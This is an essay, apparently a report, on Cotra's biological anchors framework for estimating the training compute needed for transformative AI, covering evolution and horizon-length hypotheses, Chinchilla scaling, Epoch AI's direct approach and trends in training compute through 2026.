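Even a perfect count of the computation evolution took on Earth might be misleading, because Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced it, whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 1e1000. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from places where somebody exists to collect it.

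The effect could raise the compute requirement by any number of orders of magnitude. If evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a million, a developer repeating evolution would need to simulate about a million Earths to expect one success, which would raise the requirement from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP.

How seriously to take this depends on what people can infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to compare two answers. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate room. One of these people wonders how the coin landed.

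Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people are created in a set of rooms, with tails creating a hundred times as many as heads. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers of their kind who exist. Someone in a room should then give heads and tails equal odds, because the rooms would have people in them either way. The self-indication assumption adds that existing is itself evidence for possibilities with more observers, so the same person should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

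The self-indication assumption implies that intelligence very probably evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers in our position. But the same reasoning would make anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves certain that it exists, which many people find hard to accept. The self-sampling assumption doesn't have this consequence, but it makes human existence useless as evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

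Other species can still help, because the selection effect only guarantees that humans will find intelligence among their own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools as well, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also evolved complex learning separately. Since it evolved several times, evolving it from a simple nervous system was probably not a freak event.

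This evidence does not cover two steps in the evolution of human intelligence. The first is the origin of nervous systems. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems as we know them may have evolved only once. A trait can evolve many times and still depend on an earlier step that could have been lucky. Eyes, for example, developed separately in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a shared ancestor. The second is the step from crow intelligence to human intelligence. No other species has reached the human level, though the first one to do so may take the niche before another can. A crow's brain might also work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program cannot grow into a general reasoner.

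Shulman and Bostrom also use the timing of evolution as evidence, following the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's version, someone has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. Among the successes, each hard lock will have taken about the same time, however hard it was, because anyone who got stuck ran out of time. The time left at the end will be about as long as each hard lock took. Less time left over therefore suggests more hard locks.

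Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, which suggests around five hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. That counts against the idea that evolution depended on hundreds of lucky breaks. It also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. But the method can't show how unlikely each step was, because a step with odds of one in a million would leave the same record as one with far worse odds.

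AI developers don't have to reinvent the cell, so luck before the first neurons need not matter to them. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil combined Hanson's model with an adjustment for many parallel attempts being less useful than one long one, and concluded that the selection effect adds at most six orders of magnitude. It might add none if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, because a period that short is unlikely to contain a hard step. Both answers depend heavily on Hanson's model.

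### Whether 1e41 works as an upper bound

Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less. In the remaining cases, she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The 90% includes the whole spread of the evolution hypothesis, half of which is above 1e41 FLOP. She gave that hypothesis a weight of 10% and the hypotheses that require less computation a combined 80%, so her probability that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough is at most about 85%.

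Biology does not guarantee that 1e41 FLOP would be enough, because the estimate leaves out the environment and assumes that Earth was a typical planet. Correcting either could add many orders of magnitude. But a developer with 1e41 FLOP would not have to use it to simulate evolution. Cotra notes that it would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need. Most experts who doubt that today's methods can lead to transformative AI have never considered a training run of that size. The environment and Earth's luck make evolution harder to repeat, but they have little bearing on how well gradient descent would do with the same amount of computation.

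On this reading, 1e41 is a reasonable soft ceiling, but the support for it comes mainly from machine learning and only loosely from the history of life. An error in the ceiling would also have a limited effect on a near-term forecast. If the requirement were equally likely to fall in any of the seventeen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors, each would have a probability of about 6%. Raising the ceiling to 1e47 would reduce that to about 4%.

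## How much training a brain-sized neural network would need

Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution anchors a combined 15% of her probability. She put 65% on an approach that uses biology only to set the size of the model. This approach assumes a neural network of ordinary design, somewhat larger than a brain, and extrapolates from smaller networks to estimate how much data the large one would need.

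### From the size of the model to its training compute

The model performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. Epoch AI explains that because people read three or four words a second, a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process that many words, regardless of how fast the chips run.

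To convert speed into a number of parameters, Cotra looked at how much computation existing networks do per parameter. In a simple network, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition each time the network produces an output, which is called a forward pass. Typical designs use about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. She expected a human-speed model to need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. For comparison, a synapse in the brain fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and a fighter pilot can react in a tenth of a second. Multiplying FLOP per pass by passes per second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP/s would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

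She then estimated training compute with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one useful data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α convert parameters into data, so that K × P^α is the number of data points needed. The exponent α sets how quickly the need for data grows with the model, and K sets its overall level.

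Part 2 of her report estimates K and α from learning theory and from experiments on smaller networks. Her central value for α is about 0.8, and she uses 1,700 for K in a worked example. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as much data and about 63 times as much compute.

For the brain-sized model, P^0.8 is 3.8e11. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, about two for every parameter. If each one takes 32 seconds of experience, then

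1e16 FLOP/s × 32 s × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

Cotra's median for this case is 1e31 FLOP, about twenty times lower. She gave each input a probability distribution, combined the distributions and took the median of the result, which need not match the product of the central values. The answer is also very sensitive to α, because for a model this large, raising or lowering α by 0.1 changes the data requirement by a factor of 28.

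The experience in the worked case adds up to 2e16 seconds, or about 650 million years. At four words a second, that is 8e16 words, thousands of times more than modern language models train on. The formula covers the compute needed to process that much data, but not where the data would come from.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra was least sure, of all the inputs, about H, the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon is under a second. If a network ran a simulated company and got feedback only at the end of the year, based on whether the company had made a profit, its horizon would be a year. Training compute is proportional to H, so raising H from 32 seconds to a year adds six orders of magnitude to the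 compute.

Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and split the range into three hypotheses. Within each, every order of magnitude is equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Range of horizon lengths | Middle of the range | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
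| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

Cotra guessed that networks trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of the work people do, or make it much more efficient. In her example, developers would train a customer service model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but the horizon would probably be shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word.

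Her case for long horizons starts from the claim that a single model could make the economy grow ten times faster only if it learned unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent needs far more examples than a person does, and she saw little sign of that changing soon. So she expected that developers would have to use gradient descent to find a network with its own, more efficient way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, but testing how well an animal learned took its lifetime, and generations lasted months or years. If developers need equally long tests to tell which of two similar networks learns better, the horizon is also months or years.

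Such a training run might put many copies of a model into simulated worlds, where they compete and cooperate over episodes lasting several subjective years. The copies would have to run much faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, each subjective year would take just under nine hours.

Cotra also used the formula to explain why no model in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, as a person can. She assumed a one-hour horizon and a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters running at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 2e25 FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, far more than anyone would pay for a model that learns games. Within three years, OpenAI used about that much compute to train GPT-4, although the kind of training was very different.

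Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons. OpenAI Five learned to win at Dota 2 with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. Its skill in fast fights made up for its mediocre strategy. A long-horizon skill may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn how to walk, which is complicated but gives immediate feedback, and whether to go left or right, a single choice whose outcome takes 10,000 steps to appear. Nearly all the training would go toward walking.

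But a small share of very long examples can dominate the average. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is three and a half days. Cotra tried a model in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

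Developers might also shorten the horizon deliberately. They could reward a model for steps they expect to turn out well, as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth instead of waiting to see whether the teeth decay. A model could also learn short reasoning steps, chain them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train on the results. Cotra expected these techniques to take time to develop, so she thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

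### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the speed of 1e16 FLOP/s but assumes only one parameter for each byte of the human genome, because evolution searched among genomes instead of setting every connection in the brain directly. That gives 7.5e8 parameters, 400,000 times fewer than the brain-sized network has. The horizon ranges from one to 32 years. The median requirement is 3e33 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon hypothesis, because training fewer parameters takes less data.

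Taken literally, this requires a design in which each parameter accounts for about 13 million operations per second, compared with perhaps thirty in ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could create such a design without understanding how genes direct the growth of a brain. Even if they did, gradient descent might not find good parameter values.

She took more seriously a looser reading, in which the network is an ordinary one and the size of the genome indicates only how many long-horizon examples it needs. The rest of its training uses short examples. But she thought the video game problem counted against this reading too. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same size, so if a mouse-like learner needed one hour-long example for each byte of its genome, training it would have cost only a few million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn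 this way.

### Combining the hypotheses

Cotra weighted each hypothesis by how likely she thought it was to describe the least compute that would work with 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
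| Long-horizon neural network | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | above all of them | 10% |

The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses have a combined probability of 35%, and adding the lower half of the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 50%. The median of the mixture is therefore roughly 3e34 FLOP, though it could be somewhat higher or lower because the distributions overlap. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives slightly different numbers, with a weight of 15% and a median of 1e32 FLOP for short horizons, and a weight of 20% and a median of 1e37 FLOP for long ones.

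Cotra called the long-horizon hypothesis her "naive" default because it assumes current designs and no shortcuts. She gave the medium-horizon hypothesis more weight because she expected some shortcuts to work. She thought they were quite likely to cut a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, but much less likely to cut it by five or six. She estimated an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of training, or less, would be enough, and thought someone could reasonably put that chance at a third, but not much lower.

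These weights are judgments, but the median is not very sensitive to small changes in them. Moving ten percentage points from medium to short horizons would lower the median but leave it within the medium range. An error in the data exponent, the ratio of compute to parameters, or the model size could matter much more, because all three neural network hypotheses share these assumptions.

### Chinchilla and the data term

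In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that α was too low. Its researchers trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They concluded that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as much text. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

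In Cotra's formula, equal growth means α = 1. In the discussion under a post by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated that if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, it will need ten times more compute than her report estimated. A common rule drawn from DeepMind's results, 20 tokens of text per parameter, gives a similar answer. For a model with 3e14 parameters, it implies 6e15 data points instead of 6.5e14, which raises the worked case from 2e32 to 2e33 FLOP.

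A better way of training makes transformative AI look further off in Cotra's forecast, which seems odd. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that the discovery should bring it closer, because developers could now get the same performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should be closer, and explained that the forecast moves later because Cotra sets the number of parameters by how much computation a brain does. If researchers find that a smaller network can do the same work, the forecast is still based on training the large one.

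This is a more serious problem than the error in α. Cotra had already given α a wide distribution, with substantial probability on values of 1 and above, so nostalgebraist concluded that Chinchilla mattered less than it first appeared. But the formula doesn't lower F or P when small models prove capable. A model of GPT-3's size does roughly 1.4e12 FLOP per subjective second, about four orders of magnitude less than Cotra's brain-sized network. If a transformative model needed only ten times that and the horizon stayed the same, the formula would put its training compute about five orders of magnitude below her estimate.

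Later work has questioned DeepMind's fitted equation more than its practical advice. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reconstructed the data and found that the published equation fits it poorly. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have taken hundreds of thousands of training runs, and DeepMind had about 400. The equation also disagrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind's other methods support. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concluded that DeepMind's results remain a sound guide to training language models.

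Scaling laws that are accurate for language models may still be a poor guide to systems that learn like brains. In a comment on *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), Jacob Cannell argued that Chinchilla should reduce confidence in scaling laws generally, because human brains learn from orders of magnitude less data. This difference mostly concerns K in the formula. Experiments on language models can show how their need for data grows with size, but not how low K could be with a different learning method.

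### Sparse models

Cotra's ratio of compute to parameters assumes the network uses all its parameters on every forward pass. She noted an exception in GShard, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of input to only a few specialised parts of the network. Designs like this have since become common in large language models.

A network that uses one parameter in twenty for each token does about 0.1 FLOP per parameter per pass, a tenth of the bottom of Cotra's range. To use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, it would need twenty times as many parameters as an ordinary network, and with α at 0.8 the formula would require eleven times as much data. But each token trains only the parameters it passes through, and the experiments behind the formula mostly involved networks that use every parameter for each token. If the data requirement depends on the active parameters, sparsity doesn't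 change it. Sparsity therefore makes the number of parameters a less reliable measure of size, but at this level it changes the estimate by at most about one order of magnitude.

### Has long-horizon skill needed long-horizon training?

When Cotra was writing, several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed for training. On this view, a model learns useful concepts from text, where it gets feedback on every word, and then needs only a little more training to apply them to long tasks. If so, the effective horizon is short even for a model that can work for days.

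Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task would take a skilled person and how often a model completes it. On its software tasks, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, levelled off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however much text it could generate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed two hours, and newer models have gone further.

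Task length differs from effective horizon length, but the formula shows how the two are related. If a model with as many parameters as GPT-3 (1.75e11) could learn two-hour tasks only from two-hour examples, the formula estimates that training it would take about 2e28 FLOP, more than ten times the compute of any training run so far. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but if it is at least as large as GPT-3, it learned to do two-hour tasks with far less compute than this estimate. In that case, either most of its training must have had a shorter horizon, or it must have needed far fewer examples than the formula predicts.

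Cotra had listed several ways this could happen, including imitating people and generalising from short tasks to longer ones. The results favour her short-horizon hypothesis over the medium one, at least for software, where a computer can check much of the work. They are weaker evidence against the long-horizon hypothesis, which concerns learning an unfamiliar skill over months, because a model can finish a long programming task by applying what it already knows.

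Moving the weight on medium and long horizons to the short one would lower the combined median from about 3e34 FLOP towards 1e31. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, from February 2026, says that Cotra got the compute requirement, the hard part of the forecast, "seriously wrong". It points out that Kokotajlo, who has praised her model, replaced the biological estimate with his own. The evidence on horizons and model size suggests that her requirement was too high, but nobody knows by how much because nobody has trained a model that meets her definition of transformative.

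### An estimate without biology

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" to estimating the requirement. *Now this is forecasting* explains that the approach is called direct because it predicts performance from scaling laws instead of using a stand-in such as the brain. The test is whether a model can write text that nobody can distinguish from a person's over the length of a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper. A model that could do this could presumably do the thinking the paper requires.

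The calculation starts from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln q. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's equation separates this unavoidable part from the part that falls with training:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

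N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments, and E is the irreducible loss. The two fractions add up to the gap between the model's loss and a perfect predictor's loss.

The same gap determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge, who knows the exact probabilities that both would give each word, reads a human text one token at a time. Each token raises the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it, on average, by the size of the gap. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the judge needs

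tokens needed = ln 99 ÷ gap ≈ 4.6 ÷ gap

Chinchilla's training took about 6e23 FLOP. Its loss was 0.24 nats per token above the lowest possible loss, according to DeepMind's scaling equation. With a gap of that size, an ideal judge would need about 19 tokens, roughly one sentence, to tell Chinchilla's text from human writing.

Running this calculation backwards gives the compute requirement. Suppose a paper is 10,000 tokens long and an ideal judge should need all of it. The gap must then be no more than 0.00046. With parameters and data in the best proportion, DeepMind's equation gives a requirement of 3e41 FLOP, slightly above the evolution anchor. People need more text than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a "slowdown" factor for how much more. If people need ten times as much, the gap can be ten times larger and the requirement falls to about 1e35 FLOP.

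| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal one | DeepMind's equation | Epoch AI's corrected equation |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 3e41 FLOP | 9e37 FLOP |
| Ten times as much | 9e34 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP |
| A hundred times as much | 3e28 FLOP | 6e26 FLOP |

The table gives worked examples for a 10,000-token paper, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu use ranges for the inputs, but it shows how much the result depends on those inputs. With DeepMind's equation, a tenfold change in either the slowdown or the length of the text changes the result by six and a half orders of magnitude. The figure of 9e34 is close to Cotra's combined median only because it assumes a slowdown of ten. Epoch AI corrected the equation using the same experiments, which lowers the result by about two to three and a half orders of magnitude.

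Critics also dispute what E means. They object that it is only the lowest loss that one type of network could reach on one collection of text, and may have little to do with how unpredictable human writing is. Barnett accepted that the two could differ, but argued that they should match if the networks are flexible enough to represent almost any pattern. The experiments cannot settle this because they used many orders of magnitude less compute than most of the table's entries. At 1e35 FLOP, the best ratio of parameters to tokens would require about 4e18 tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much text as large language models use today.

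The test is probably too strict. A model could transform research even if anyone could tell its writing from a person's, so the direct approach is better read as an upper bound on the compute required. But a finished paper does not record all the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind it, and a model could learn to imitate papers without learning to do the research. Developers also now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can make it more useful without making its writing more like a person's. DeepMind's equation describes only text prediction, so it leaves out any gains from that training.

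## How fast training compute has grown

The compute used in training runs is easier to measure than the biological requirements, but developers seldom publish a total, so most figures are outsiders' estimates based on other details.

### Estimating the size of a run

When analysts know enough about a model's design, they count its operations. A forward pass through an ordinary network takes two operations per parameter for every token, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations:

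training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

GPT-3 had 1.75e11 parameters and trained on 3e11 tokens, which gives 3.2e23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, analysts count only the parameters active for each token.

The other main method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large runs it is typically 30% to 50%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, gives the example of Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model whose training took about 2,500 days of V100 time. At a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

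The two methods often agree well. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applied both to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that trained on two gaming chips for five or six days. The hardware method gave 5.0e17 FLOP and counting operations gave 4.7e17.

When developers say little about a recent model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off how much compute the model probably took. These estimates assume a link between compute and performance, so Epoch AI warns against using them to study that link.

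Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how far off they could be, at 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate of about 2e25 FLOP is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The true number could be anywhere from 7e23 to 6e26 FLOP.

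GPT-4 appears to have used 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, but the estimate for GPT-4 alone could be off by 1.5 orders of magnitude in either direction. An error that large makes any comparison of two neighbouring models unreliable. It matters much less over a longer period. If the last point in a thirteen-year series is off by 1.5 orders of magnitude, the growth rate changes by just over 0.1 orders of magnitude per year.

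The totals also exclude the experiments that came before the training run that produced the model. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers. Modern chips do lower-precision arithmetic faster, so some of the growth in FLOP reflects simpler operations.

### From 15 systems to several thousand

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems released between 2012 and 2017 and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold per year. AlphaGo Zero, at the top of their chart, had used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

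Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each order of magnitude produced less progress than people had supposed, and progress should slow when compute growth slows.

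The growth did slow. Training GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued until the middle of 2025, the largest run would have used about 3e31 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude more than any known run had used by then.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. A group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than other systems of the time, but compute in this group doubled more slowly, about every 10 months. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line through both groups, which made the jump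 from ordinary to very large models look like faster growth.

That explanation is plausible, but the large-model group contained only 16 models. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition and then devised a statistical rule to justify the choice. They acknowledged that the group's slower growth might be noise.

Two years later Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates. It found that since 2010, compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 a year for models among the ten largest at their release. Growth for the largest models had slowed to a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to play simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch AI suggested that early researchers had been running small experiments on hardware that could support much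 larger ones, and that growth slowed once they needed dedicated clusters, but it was not confident in this explanation.

Epoch AI summarised the trend as growth of four to five times a year and tested it by projecting forwards from GPT-3. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the projection for the largest model was 1e25 FLOP at four times a year and 3e25 at five times a year. The estimate for GPT-4 is between the two. The test is limited because Epoch had fitted the trend partly to the models it was predicting. Data from before GPT-3 were consistent with growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year.

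Later models are a fairer check on the projection. Extending it to July 2025 gives 4e26 FLOP if training compute grows fourfold a year and 1.1e27 FLOP if it grows fivefold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate comes from a trend line fitted to the five largest language models at each date, which rises about 10,000-fold in total. GPT-3 and Grok 4 each held the record for training compute, and the increase from one to the other is only about 1,700-fold, or 4.3-fold a year. The increase is probably smaller because GPT-3 was so far ahead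 of the other language models of 2020.

### Ten orders of magnitude, then twelve

Training compute grew much more slowly before 2010. OpenAI later added older systems to its chart, beginning with the Perceptron of 1959, an early neural network, and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. The periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed are hardly visible in the data. Sevilla and colleagues found a slightly shorter doubling time of about 20 months, and both estimates are close to Moore's law. OpenAI aimed for its pre-2012 figures to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

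| Model | Released | Training compute | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1959 | roughly 1e6 FLOP | 21 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5e17 FLOP | 9.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 2e23 FLOP | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 FLOP | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 FLOP | 1.4 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | 5e25 FLOP | 1.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6e26 FLOP | less than 0.1 |
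| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5e26 FLOP | 0 |

In Sevilla and colleagues' trend for the early period, training compute rises from 3e4 FLOP in 1952 to 2e14 in 2010, almost ten orders of magnitude in 58 years. Grok 4, fifteen years later, used another twelve orders of magnitude more, though this somewhat overstates the growth because it compares the typical milestone system of 2010 with the record-holder of 2025. From AlexNet, a better starting point, to Grok 4, compute rose by nine orders of magnitude in just under thirteen years, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The rate before 2010 was 0.17 a year, so compute now grows as much in one year as it used to in four.

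If the pre-2010 pace had continued, a milestone system in 2026 would take between 1e17 and 2e17 FLOP to train, less than AlexNet used in 2012. Training runs would reach the lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP in the 2060s and Grok 4's training compute around 2080. Actual training runs passed 1e24 FLOP between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Someone in 2010 who expected the old trend to continue could reasonably have thought that training compute wouldn't reach any of the biological estimates until the second half of the century or later. Because growth sped up, that forecast would have been wrong about the date even if every biological estimate in it was right. If we give each order of magnitude an equal chance of containing the threshold, a year of growth at the present pace is about four times as likely to reach it as a year at the old pace.

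The acceleration is unlikely to be an accident of which systems the analysts chose. Sevilla and colleagues' data include only 19 systems from before 2010, so the early doubling time could be anywhere between 17 and 29 months, but even the low end of that range is well above the later doubling time of 4 to 9 months. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes either rate. Training compute began to grow faster at the change, without a sudden jump. This fits OpenAI's account, in which researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning before 2012, then learned to train on a few of them, later on dozens, and eventually on far more.

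### Spending, chips and time

The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2 times a year, very close to the measured trend.

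Training costs have risen partly because runs have become longer, and a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays for twice as many chip-hours. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the annual growth in cost by 1.4 shows that spending on the chips in use at any one moment has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year.

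| Source of growth | Rate per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips in use at one time | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| More compute per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.17 |
| All three | 5.2 times | 0.72 |

About a quarter of the growth comes from chips that deliver more compute per dollar, and the rest comes from larger budgets. Compute per dollar is rising by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, about as fast as total training compute grew before 2010. With constant budgets, training compute would still be growing at roughly that rate, so nearly all of the acceleration comes from companies spending more on each run.

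The three rates cover different periods, so their close fit to the measured trend is partly luck. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found slower growth in costs, 2.4 times a year since 2016. They charged each run for the share of the chips' value that it used up, plus energy. As a check, they also priced the runs at cloud rental rates for the same chips and found growth of 2.5 times a year. Combined with an older estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.35 times a year, the 2.4 figure explains compute growth of only 3.2 times a year. Using the upper ends of both margins of error gives 4.6 times a year.

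Chip value has also grown unevenly. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. A growth rate measured over three years therefore depends heavily on when the measurement starts and ends.

Epoch AI has also broken the growth down by physical quantities instead of spending, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. A few runs have estimates of utilisation, which improved by about 10% a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate, because beyond a certain number of months a developer does better to start later with newer chips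 and methods.

### What the totals have missed since 2025

Until GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025 to widespread disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

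The newer model performed better with less compute largely because developers had begun to rely on reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate the model's attempts at problems. Outsiders who know the number of parameters and the amount of training text can estimate the compute used in the first stage of training, but they can't estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning from those two numbers.

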